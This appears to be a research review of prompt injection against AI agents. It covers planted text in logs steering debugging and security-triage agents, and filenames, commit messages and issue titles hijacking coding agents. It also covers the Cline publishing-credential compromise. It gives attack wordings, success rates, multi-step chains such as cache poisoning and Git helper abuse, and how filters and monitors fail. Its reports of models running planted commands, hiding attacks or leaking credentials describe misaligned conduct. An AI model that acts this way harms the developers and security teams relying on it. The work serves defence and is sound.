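The first three columns of figures are for the active prompt. In the trials on harmless logs, 50 per model, Llama issued dangerous commands 44% of the time, so it is a risky debugging agent even without an attacker. Some of the harmless texts reported incidents that staff had already resolved, which Shah included to see whether a model would repeat the old repair. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on planted ones, so the attacks don't seem to have made it more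 likely to do so overall, although they did sometimes determine which command it ran.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but it issued dangerous commands in 31 of 160 trials on the planted logs and in none on the harmless logs. Shah describes these as investigation and repair commands that the model came up with itself, under the influence of the planted text. Sonnet also flagged an injection in 115 of the 160 trials, so frequent detection didn't stop it from issuing dangerous commands.

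In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the outside address to which it would have sent data, but then ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. Other models treated the log as an authority. Devstral 2 justified one planted command by noting that the logs documented the resolution, and ran it in all five trials. GPT-4o resisted an openly worded override but obeyed a text that cited an invented procedure, in five out of five trials each. These results are for individual texts, but they fit the evidence on tool errors, where planted steps worked best when they looked routine.

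The study has limits that affect its comparison with Tenet. Shah wrote all the texts himself and didn't check his patterns for dangerous commands against human judgement. The 160 trials per model are repeats of 32 texts, but his confidence intervals treat each trial as independent, so they are probably too narrow. He ran the tests in April 2026 on models that their developers have since replaced. He didn't test finished products, though he found that cloud providers' filters missed nearly all the planted texts.

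### Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% in one test and 90% in another

Part of the gap between the LogJack and GhostJacking results comes from how each measured success. Tenet counted a success when the agent made the change the attacker wanted. In the Cloudflare attack, the attacker planted a report of a fault in the DNS records, and the agent could carry out the "repair" in its own way. Shah's hijack rate would exclude an agent that reached the attacker's goal with a command of its own. His influence rate of 19.4% is the fairer comparison, but even that rate might exclude the Cloudflare attack, since his list of dangerous command types doesn't include DNS changes.

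The Datadog attack is harder to explain this way. Its planted text instructed Claude Code to download and run a package, and Sonnet 4.6 complied at least once. LogJack included six attacks that would run an attacker's code, one through a malicious package, and Sonnet 4.6 complied with none of them in 30 trials under each prompt. Both researchers looked for much the same outcome, so the difference must have come from the text or the setup.

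The attack text is the likelier cause. Shah used the same 32 attacks on every model and didn't revise them when a model refused. Tenet was looking for an attack that worked and has shown it can use one AI session to refine wording against another, though it's unclear from the reports whether it developed the Cloudflare and Datadog texts this way. Persistence can make a large difference, as it did in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. A fixed set of attacks can therefore have a low average success rate even if one carefully chosen attack would succeed often.

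The setups also differed. Shah gave the models a short system prompt and a few tools, while Tenet used Claude Code, which has its own instructions and is built to complete a developer's tasks. Tenet's user asked the agent to deal with problems in the logs, which gave it a reason to act on whatever the logs described. This may explain why Claude Code did no better than Sonnet 4.6 alone, even though OpenAI's and Google's coding products resisted planted tool errors that had worked on bare models. In those tests, the errors interrupted a search unrelated to repairs. Tenet also recommends that a person approve every command before an agent runs it, which suggests that its test agents could act without approval. If so, its results may not carry over to developers who review each command.

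A defender who wants to know how Sonnet 4.6 handles crude or generic attacks should give more weight to LogJack. Tenet's results are more relevant to a determined attacker who can test against the same product first. However, Tenet's 90% rate is for one attack on one configuration, and the company benefits from a high number. Running Tenet's texts in Shah's test and Shah's texts in Claude Code, with the same definition of success, would settle the matter.

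### Why a restriction worked where a warning failed

Tenet reports that agents ran its code even when detailed system prompts included an instruction to ignore untrusted data. Shah found that a sentence in the system prompt nearly eliminated the attack on seven of eight models. These results are compatible because the two instructions require the model to do different things.

A warning about untrusted data only helps if the model recognises that the data it is reading is untrusted. According to TechSpective, Sternberg attributes the failures to the agent reasoning its way to the planted fix and treating it as the result of its own investigation. The warning then never seems to apply. Tenet offers little evidence for this explanation and gives no figures for its tests with warnings, but Patel and Pai's comparison of error formats also suggests it.

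Shah's restriction told the agent not to execute any fixes, whatever their source, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The results on harmless logs suggest that it stopped repairs in general, including the planted ones, because under the passive prompt no model issued a dangerous command on those logs either. The restriction is therefore no use to a developer who wants the agent to fix unresolved issues, which was the request in Tenet's test. Shah didn't try a warning about untrusted logs, and Tenet doesn't report trying a ban on repairs, so neither has compared the two instructions on the same attack.

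Even a clear ban works only if the model follows it, and Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. Software can enforce limits more reliably. Tenet's free tool for Claude Code and Cursor, agent-jackstop, tells the agent to distrust tool output, but it also blocks outbound network access by default, stops commands from reading credentials and requires a person to approve every command. Tenet says that blocking network access alone is enough to prevent the attacker's download and the data leak. That would stop the package attacks through Sentry and Datadog, but not necessarily the Cloudflare attack, in which the agent changes the DNS records through a connection the company deliberately gave it.

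A company could remove its agent's permission to make changes. Shah points out that an agent that can only read logs and describe cloud resources can't redirect a domain or widen an account's permissions, even if it treats everything in the log as true. But it could still repeat the attacker's false finding in its report, and the person who asked for the report might then make the change the attacker wanted.

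## Can text in security logs change what an AI analyst concludes?

Planted text can lead an AI analyst to call an attack harmless, leave it out of a summary or blame the wrong machine. In LogJack and GhostJacking, the attacker needed the agent to run a command or change a setting. With an AI analyst, a wrong verdict is enough, so even an assistant that can only write text is a useful target. Measured success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the wording and the task. In a November 2026 test of Gemini 4, planted instructions never worked, but a plausible excuse for the suspicious activity sometimes did.

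### What the AI reads

A security operations centre (SOC) gathers log entries from a company's computers into a searchable database, usually called a SIEM. Detection software raises an alert when entries look suspicious, and an analyst decides whether to investigate. Analysts can't keep up with the number of alerts, so security teams have begun to hand this first decision, known as triage, to AI.

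*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes such a system, built for a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. For each alert, the model receives up to 25 log entries and background on the people and devices involved, such as a person's role and usual hours. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and a list of the entries it relied on. If the verdict is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closes the alert without an analyst seeing it. Other assistants summarise recent logs or recommend a response.

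Strangers write much of this evidence, as they do in Cloudflare's firewall logs. They choose the browser identification (User-Agent) and web address in a request, and the username in a failed login. An attacker who has broken into a machine also chooses the command-line arguments of the programs they run there.

Defenders can't delete these fields without losing evidence, because a web address may contain the attack itself and a program's arguments often show what it did. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates intruders in the cloud, argues that cloud providers should record these fields faithfully and that anyone who feeds the log to a model should treat the log as untrusted.

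### Summaries that named the wrong computer

The security company LevelBlue published two simple demonstrations in *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* in September 2025 and a third in *Scenario 3* the following year. In each, a model had to summarise a log entry for a security analyst, and the planted text contained an instruction to change the reported source of the activity without mentioning the change.

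| Log | Where the text was | What the summary reported |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Browser identification; in a second run, the requested web address | A false source address |
| Remote login (SSH) | Login name | A false source address |
| Windows failed login | Account name and domain | A false source address and a false workstation name, "PAYROLL" |

The Windows summary also advised the analyst to check the false address for malicious activity. An attacker could use this to send investigators to the payroll department while continuing the attack elsewhere. The 20-character username limit given in Windows documentation offered no protection, because the event log recorded all 120 characters that LevelBlue put in each of the two fields.

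None of the summaries included the planted text. The Windows summary even described the login as having no domain, although the domain field held half of the instructions. An analyst would have to open the original entry to notice the planted text, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews with 25 SOC staff, identifies over-reliance on AI as a central concern.

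These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. LevelBlue published one output for each case and withheld the names of the models. The system prompt had no warning about untrusted logs, and each model received a single log entry. LevelBlue also sells security services. A developer could prevent this particular error by having ordinary software copy the source address into the summary from the log field that the server fills in.

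### Hidden attacks in *Poisoning the Watchtower*

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often planted text hides an attack from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They generated 200 synthetic log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one attacker-controlled field of each malicious entry. The model had to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The planted text succeeded if the model labelled the entry benign, left out or played down the attack in its summary, or recommended no action.

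The researchers tried four kinds of text. Direct orders to disregard earlier instructions never changed a classification and rarely worked on the other tasks. Text made to look encoded never worked, which serves as a rough control because it suggests that the model seldom missed these attacks by itself. The other two kinds often succeeded. One was written as if by a security administrator who had approved the entry ("false authority" in the table), and the other imitated the end of the log and added a forged verdict ("forged ending").

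| Task and planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Keyword filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify, forged ending | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise, forged ending | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend, forged ending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

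The first defence put each field inside labelled tags and told the model the contents were data. The keyword-filter defence kept the tags and also replaced text that looked like an injection. The last defence kept the tags, left out the filter and limited the model's output to a few set answers.

Summaries were the easiest target. With no defence, the forged ending succeeded 96% of the time. The summaries never explicitly labelled the attack benign. They omitted it, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a monitor that checked only for a wrong label would have missed every case.

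Pandey and Bhujang report that the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. Both averages include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For the two kinds that did work, the average fell from about 50% to 24%, so an attacker who knows which wording to use can still succeed about a quarter of the time.

Restricting answers to a fixed set of labels also made one attack more successful. False authority changed 15% of classifications with labelled fields alone and 33% with the restriction added. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice between two labels makes the false claim more persuasive, but they list three labels when describing the defence. They also say the software applies the restriction after the model has answered. If so, the extra benign labels came from how the software fitted answers to the template, and a better template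 might avoid them.

### Where a simulated analyst went wrong

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a program that imitates an AI analyst without calling a model, so other researchers can repeat the tests for free. It uses success rates from earlier research on prompt injection. The program predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but they hid none from GPT-4o-mini. For the forged ending in undefended summaries, it predicted a success rate of 95%, and the measured rate was 96%. However, it underestimated how well that attack worked against the defences.

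Across all the tests, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.22 for classification, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations. The predictions were off by an average of 22 to 30 percentage points. Earlier models often obeyed direct orders, but developers have since trained models to resist them. A simulation built on the older results therefore leads defenders to prepare for the wrong attack.

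### Higher rates in LogInject

In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain planted text. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take control of the output. With no special defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most.

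These rates are far above Pandey and Bhujang's average of 26.6%, but half the texts in that average were of kinds that almost never worked. Their best attack on summaries did better than LogInject's maximum. The studies also used different models and had different aims, so they don't show whether production models are generally more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini.

Karanjai and colleagues also split an instruction across several log entries, which the model put back together as it read them. This attack evades a filter that checks one entry at a time, and it succeeded 76.4% of the time. They then combined an input filter, a stricter prompt and a check on the output, which cut successful attacks by 90.4% and left a success rate of 8.4%. An attacker can send thousands of requests to a public website, so that rate may be enough if one success hides the entry that matters.

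### Forensic agents and the analyst's wording

Investigators also use agents after a break-in to search an affected computer for traces of the intruder. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima tested an agent connected through MCP to the forensic tool Velociraptor. The attacker already controlled a Windows computer and had set up a scheduled task, a common way to make malicious software run again. The task's arguments contained text that imitated the end of the tool's result, followed by a fake order from an administrator to report that the scan had found no threat.

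Nakajima gave four models the same investigation with four different prompts, 50 times each. Prompt A asked for a detailed review in a fixed data format, and the later prompts were progressively more casual. The table shows how often the agent hid the malicious task.

| Analyst's prompt | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fixed format) | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
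| B (concise) | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| C (brief) | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| D (casual) | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

The wording of the analyst's prompt strongly affected the results. Qwen3-235B never hid the task with prompt A but always hid it with prompt B. Nakajima concludes that a fixed output format reduces the attack's success rate to about 0% on all models, but gpt-oss-120B still hid the task in 6 of 50 trials.

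The format may not fully explain the result either, because Prompt A also told the agent which warning signs to look for and included a sample answer. The sample was marked as suspicious and listed a file called update.exe, the same name as the program in the attacker's task, so a model that copied from it would have counted as resisting the attack. Pandey and Bhujang's results with fixed answers are another reason to doubt that format alone is a strong defence. Nakajima's slides also don't report how often the agent missed the same malicious task without planted text, so some of the failures under the casual prompts may be ordinary oversights.

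### Cover stories against Gemini 4

The only known use of this technique by real attackers seems to have been crude. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) mentions one malware sample found in the wild that attempted an injection against AI-assisted analysis. Nakajima's slides describe such a sample, first reported in 2025, which ordered the AI to forget its instructions and report no malware. Pandey and Bhujang found such direct orders ineffective at changing the AI's classification, even with GPT-4o-mini.

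Canale's results on newer models are similar. He ran the same simulated attacks with and without planted instructions to separate the effect of the text from the model's ordinary mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed one case because of the text and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated some cases as more serious when they contained planted instructions, so a crude injection can draw attention to the attack it was meant to hide.

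Canale then used another model as an attacker. It wrote text for fields such as a program's path or the stated reason for a change, and revised it repeatedly using only the verdict as feedback. The texts that worked offered an innocent explanation or cited a ticket number rather than giving orders. One such explanation was that engineers had authorised the program for an urgent repair.

Flash-Lite closed 19 of the 46 cases with no planted text. The attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases with no planted text, and the attacker got it to close 17% of the other 24, or about four more. It closed all of those on the first attempt, and up to three more attempts didn't add any. These are small samples from a simulated company, and a real attacker often couldn't see whether an alert had been closed.

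A warning to treat log fields as data, which Canale's prompt included, doesn't help much against a cover story, because the model takes the story as fact rather than as an instruction. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports that a filter built for security logs raised detection of injections from 25.0% to 94.5% on the paper's own test set, but a false ticket number gives a filter that looks for instructions little to detect. The system would need to check the claim against a record the attacker can't write to, such as the ticket database.

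### Attacks the AI misses without any planted text

AI analysts also close alerts for many real attacks when nobody has tried to fool them. In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 left 12 of 39 detected attacks with no open alert, and Flash-Lite left 17. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents missed 40.4% of real attacks on its benchmark. The miss rate fell to 3.1% with a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to keep it, and it passed 18.4% of alerts to human analysts.

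Limiting which alerts the model may close addresses both problems. Canale's complete system combined related evidence before triage and sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. The model could close other alerts only if its confidence was at least 0.9. Across three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's output, and the model hid none of the other 25. The revising attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. It got the targeted alert closed twice, but in both cases the attack had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

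The protection is incomplete. In three new periods with no adaptive attacker, Gemini 4 hid four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. Seven targets are too few to estimate how often a cover story would succeed against the complete system.

### False leads, refusals and misused tools

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's Salesforce poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists four things an attacker can gain through logs: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and tool calls of the attacker's choosing. Seymour tested which attacker-controlled fields make it into a production SIEM and then influence agents, which most of the other studies don't test. The poster's abstract gives no success rates. Of the four outcomes, suppressed detections have by far the best support, with measurements from several independent studies.

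Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured how often planted log text could create a false lead, in this case a summary directing analysts to an attacker's email address. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs on five small open models, but the rate depended heavily on how many log entries the system held. With only ten entries, one of them planted, the rate was 60.4%. With 50, the model still received the planted entry every time but never followed it, and with 100, the search step never retrieved it. Short, focused searches are therefore the riskiest, and analysts often make them when they investigate something suspicious. Nakajima demonstrated a more damaging false lead, in which the agent reported a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as malicious and invented reasons for doing so, but didn't measure how often this worked.

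The evidence is weakest for attacks that make the agent refuse to analyse, since only Seymour lists this attack, without giving figures. It is plausible, because OpenClaw refused to act when it detected planted text in its own logs. If a SOC agent stopped work at every suspected injection, an attacker could block an investigation by planting text crude enough to be detected. In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 instead treated the case as more serious, which is much safer.

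Shah measured how often debugging agents run planted commands, but the evidence that security agents can be made to misuse their tools consists of demonstrations. In one demonstration by Nakajima, the planted text asked the agent to open a note on the compromised computer as part of the investigation. The note led the agent to run the attacker's program with Velociraptor's high privileges. Nakajima found that the agent was more likely to flag an injection when the text asked it to run the program directly. In other demonstrations, the agent ran an attacker's program on a connected Linux machine and sent data out through one of Velociraptor's functions. Giving the agent Velociraptor's more limited "investigator" role blocks these actions, but the agent can still hide an attack or report a harmless program as malicious.

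## Can a filename, a commit message or an issue title hijack an agent?

Filenames, commit messages and issue titles can all hijack an agent, but the evidence is strongest for issue titles. In 2025, planted filenames steered two coding assistants, though one of them didn't comply every time. The evidence for commit messages is mostly one demonstrated attack, with no reported success rate. A planted issue title worked in every reported test against a copy of one project's automated agent. An attacker most likely used the same flaw to steal the credential behind an unauthorised software release in February 2026.

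### Filenames in Copilot Chat and Windsurf

Many coding assistants list the project's files in the prompt so that the model knows what it is working with. The security company Tenable planted instructions in that list in two products, both of which appended the filenames to the user's message. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* covers version 0.28.0 of GitHub's assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor, running Claude Sonnet 4. *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* covers version 1.10.7 of Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, running the SWE-1 model.

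Most file systems limit a name to about 255 characters, so Tenable wrote the filename as a sentence asking any AI assistant that saw it to open the file and follow the longer instructions inside. The user never had to mention the file. In Copilot Chat, typing "hello" was enough to start the attack, and in Windsurf the user asked for help getting started with the project.

The file planted for Copilot Chat contained instructions to run a setup script, which sent the contents of a local file to an outside website. Tenable says this didn't work every time but doesn't give a success rate. Some of the actions also needed the user's approval, though Tenable argues that people approve such requests quickly and that running a setup script looks normal in a new project. Tenable also tried a version without a script, in which the assistant itself sent the data to a web address. That version requires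 planting fewer files, but the user has to approve more actions.

Windsurf was more exposed because its tool for reading web pages needed no approval. The planted file caused the agent to open a web address on the attacker's site that contained details of the user and the project, including file contents. Once the user had accepted the folder as trusted and typed a first message, the agent sent the data without another click. Tenable suggested that Windsurf require approval for this tool.

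Tenable could still reproduce the Copilot attack on 20 October 2025, but Microsoft declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Both tests used models that are now well over a year old, and neither advisory gives the number of trials. The tests show that a filename can start an attack, but give little indication of how often a current model would follow instructions in a filename.

### Which agents load names and Git data

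Filenames still reach newer agents. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined 12 coding and general-purpose agents, including Cline and OpenCode, which are open-source coding agents that work with models from several companies. They had a language model search each agent's source code for places where text enters the context. To guard against that model's errors, their software then put random strings in those places and checked whether the strings appeared in the requests sent to the agent's model. The table shows some of the text they found these agents load without a request from the user.

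| Agent and version | Loaded automatically | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.88 | Git status, last five commit subjects, branch name, Git username | Highest |
| Gemini CLI 0.39.0 | Tree of file and folder names | Second highest |
| Qwen Code 0.14.4 | Tree of file and folder names | Second highest |
| Cline 3.77.0 | List of files in the workspace | Second highest |
| Kimi CLI 1.33.0 | Recent commits, changed files and branch, for one type of sub-agent | Second highest |
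| Codex 0.120.0 | Current folder, command shell, date, network policy | Second highest |

Codex loads the current folder's path but not a list of its files, so a planted filename reaches the model only if the agent lists the folder during a task. An automatic listing is therefore a design choice. An agent can work without one, but needs an extra tool call when it has to see the filenames.

Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could spread an instruction over several file and folder names, or bury the names deep in a downloaded package. But their detailed attacks on Cline and Gemini CLI start from a GitHub issue and a concealed instruction file rather than a filename. In their automated tests, some folder names were also too restricted to carry the instructions. The study is therefore good evidence that filenames reach the prompt, but much weaker evidence that models follow instructions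 placed in them.

### A commit message that reached Claude Code

Most software projects use Git to track changes. Git stores a message and an author name with each set of changes, called a commit. Contributors write both, and they also name the branches, or parallel versions of the project, that they work on.

Li and colleagues demonstrated an attack that begins with a commit message:

1. A contributor submits harmless code. One of the commits has a very long subject line, and GitHub's default view cuts it off before the planted part.
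2. The maintainer reviews the code and merges it.
3. She starts Claude Code and asks it to correct formatting problems. Claude Code has already loaded the subject lines of the five latest commits into its system prompt.
4. The planted part imitates the layout of a CLAUDE.md instruction file and describes a required header for JavaScript files. Claude Code adds the header to a file.
5. Aider, a second coding agent, is running in the background and watching the project for comments addressed to it. The header is such a comment. It asks Aider to change Claude Code's settings so that shell commands are allowed.

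This works only in the unusual case where the maintainer uses both agents, has Aider's watching mode switched on, and starts Claude Code while the planted commit is still among the last five. The paper gives no success rate for the chain. Claude Code only adds a line that looks like a house style, which may be why it complied.

A simpler version could affect code review. If a maintainer switches to the contributor's branch and starts Claude Code there, the commit messages enter the system prompt before she has decided whether to accept the code. A model trained to prioritise its system prompt over all other input may then give a stranger's commit message more weight than a file it reads later.

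The evidence on author names is thinner still. The command that Claude Code runs automatically prints only a short identifier and the subject line of each commit, so its output doesn't include author names. Claude Code also loads a Git username, but it comes from the developer's own settings, which a contributor can't change by submitting code. An agent that asks for the full history would see author names, which can contain almost any text, but there seems to be no published attack that uses one. Claude Code and Kimi CLI also load branch names, but there seems to be no published attack that uses one to persuade a model. The best-known attack through a branch name didn't involve persuasion.

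### Attacks that don't need to persuade the model

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes an attack on the version of Codex that runs in OpenAI's cloud. Codex copies a repository into a container, a sealed-off workspace, and logs in to GitHub with a short-lived token. Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, found that Codex didn't clean up the branch name before using it. An attacker could put shell commands in the name, and the container would execute them and expose the token. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers also used Unicode characters to hide the commands in the interface.

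This is an ordinary command injection, a type of flaw much older than language models. The attack works even if the model never reads the branch name, so training the model to resist planted instructions would make no difference. The usual fix is for the software to pass the name to the shell strictly as data.

GitSpawn, which Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published on 1 September 2026, also bypasses the model. It relies on a Git setting that names a helper program for Git to run during routine operations, such as checking which files have changed. Coding agents run these checks constantly. If an attacker has set the helper to a malicious command, the agent's harmless check makes Git run it. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* reports that Rosales found eight paths for this attack in seven agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and that four were still open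 when he published.

Rosales stresses that cloning a repository from the internet can't deliver the malicious setting, because a clone doesn't copy the sender's Git settings. The victim has to receive the folder with its settings inside, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive.

grith, which sells a security product for coding agents, tested a harmless version of the attack on Git 2.43.0. The command ran under Git's default settings. It also ran with a protection that Git introduced in 2022 and that many commentators recommend, because that protection covers a different way of delivering the setting. Clearing the helper setting each time Git starts did block it. grith found that recent versions of Claude Code do this, while OpenAI closed the hole in version 0.131.0 of Codex. OpenAI notes that the helper ran outside the Codex sandbox and without an approval prompt. The agent had only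 asked Git for a status report, so a user checking its commands would have seen nothing suspicious.

Other flaws do work through a cloned repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports Rosales's finding that a cloned repository could run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the agent asked whether the user trusted the project. Cursor fixed this three days after his report. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes project files that run code after the user has accepted the project but before the first prompt. In both cases, the code runs before the model has received a task.

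Li and colleagues' attack on Cline combines planted text with a flaw in Cline's software. In their scenario, a maintainer asks Cline to check a GitHub issue, warns it that the issue may contain an injection, and tells it to print any such text without following it. But Cline finds tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's reply, and the attacker has formatted the planted text as a call to write files. When the model prints the text as instructed, Cline runs the call.

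Later sessions read in the resulting files that the attacker's contributions need no review, and the files also turn on automatic approval of commands. Li and colleagues made the attack work with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but again gave no success rate. Cline has since released a version meant to reduce the risk. The model's correct response to the injection triggered the attack, so a better detector inside the model wouldn't have helped.

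### Agents that strangers can start

Most of the attacks so far need a developer to open a project. Many projects now run agents automatically, in workflows that GitHub starts when a particular event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. An agent may then label the issue, look for duplicates and reply. Other agents review each pull request, which is a proposed change to the code.

A stranger can therefore decide when such an agent runs, and usually nobody is present to approve its commands. The machine it runs on often holds credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) acknowledges that agents in these pipelines must read untrusted text to do their work. *GitInject* (2026) attributes the danger to the combination of private data, outside content and a way to send information out.

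The workflow's prompt often includes the outsider's text from the start. CyberScoop reports that the security company Aikido found commit messages and pull request text in the prompts of pipelines built on Gemini, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's own AI service. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) found that GitHub's Copilot agent received an issue's title and description inside labelled tags. The researchers learned this by asking the agent to write out its context, and an attacker could easily do the same to find out which format to imitate.

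### The Cline compromise

Cline's developers added an agent of this kind to their own project on 21 December 2025. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Code and could execute shell commands. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title directly into the prompt. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials:

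1. The attacker opens an issue with a title worded as a tool error. It claims that the agent must install a helper package before it can use GitHub's command-line program, and that it should then continue with the issue.
2. The agent installs the package. An installation script inside the package runs the attacker's code, which the model has no chance to inspect.
3. The code fills the project's cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub responds by deleting the genuine entries, and the code puts altered ones in their place.
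4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, a separate workflow that publishes a nightly test version of Cline loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs alongside the publishing credentials and can copy them.
5. The attacker uses the credentials to publish a malicious version of Cline. The ones for the nightly version also work for the main release, because the extension marketplaces tie credentials to the publisher, not to a single product.

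The issue-reading workflow could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything. The attacker got past these limits because the workflow shared a cache with a more powerful one. Restricting the agent's GitHub token was therefore not enough to contain an attacker who could run commands.

Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt, though the account doesn't give the number of attempts. The result is still striking because Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition.

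The issue title's position in the prompt probably explains much of the difference. Planted text in the competition arrived through tools, whereas Cline's workflow put the title in the message that described the agent's job, giving it the same authority as the project's own instructions. The title was also worded as a tool error, a format that raised compliance on some models in Patel and Pai's experiments, and Khan could tailor the wording to one known prompt. Nobody has tested these factors separately. Having the agent fetch the title with a tool would at least mark it as outside text.

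Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, sent several reminders and published the details on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* states that the team removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But the team deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The npm page it checked afterward showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

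At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose log flaw Eye Security had investigated. The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated a few minutes later, so the bad release was the current version for about eight hours.

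Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Fewer people were probably affected, because security scanners and automated build systems also download packages. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes Microsoft as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

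The harm was small compared with what the credentials allowed. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no other change in the package. Cline's editor extensions, which had passed 5 million installs by the company's own count, were unaffected because the team had correctly replaced the credentials for them.

### How the attacker probably got the token

No public evidence establishes that the attacker got in through an issue title, though many summaries of the incident say so and the inference is reasonable. Cline confirms that a third party used a compromised token, and explains how an attacker "could" have obtained one through the issue-reading agent. It doesn't say that this attacker did so, and it identifies no malicious issue. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also connects the release to Khan's finding, but offers no independent evidence of how the attacker got in.

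The best evidence comes from Cline's workflow records, where Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly publishing workflow between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and made public. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and the extension marketplace OpenVSX. A week later, someone used the npm token.

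To poison the cache, the intruder needed to run code in one of the project's workflows, and anyone with a GitHub account could do this through the issue-reading agent. Khan calls this "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The failures began before Khan published, so the intruder didn't learn of the flaw from that post. They could have found it independently, because Aikido had already described the same kind of misconfiguration. The person who poisoned the cache probably also published the release, but this too is an assumption.

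The incident is therefore strong evidence that someone stole Cline's publishing credentials, and moderate evidence that the theft began with an agent. Khan's tests show that a planted issue title could have started it.

### Comment and Control

Two months later, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported similar weaknesses in agents from three vendors. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. In an account reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan calls the attack Comment and Control because the attacker uses GitHub both to send instructions and to collect what the agent steals.

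| Agent | Planted text | What starts the agent | Where the credentials appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | The pull request | A comment presenting them as a security finding |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | The issue or comment | A public comment |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden comment in an issue | A maintainer assigning the issue to it | A file in a new pull request |

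Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed code for vulnerabilities, copied the title directly into its prompt, as Cline's workflow did. It also placed no limits on which commands the agent could run, and the agent's process had access to the project's credentials. The planted title made Claude list the running processes along with their settings, which included an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token.

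The attack on Copilot required a maintainer to act, but it was harder for that person to notice. The instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent reading the original text receives. The maintainer saw an ordinary request and assigned it to Copilot.

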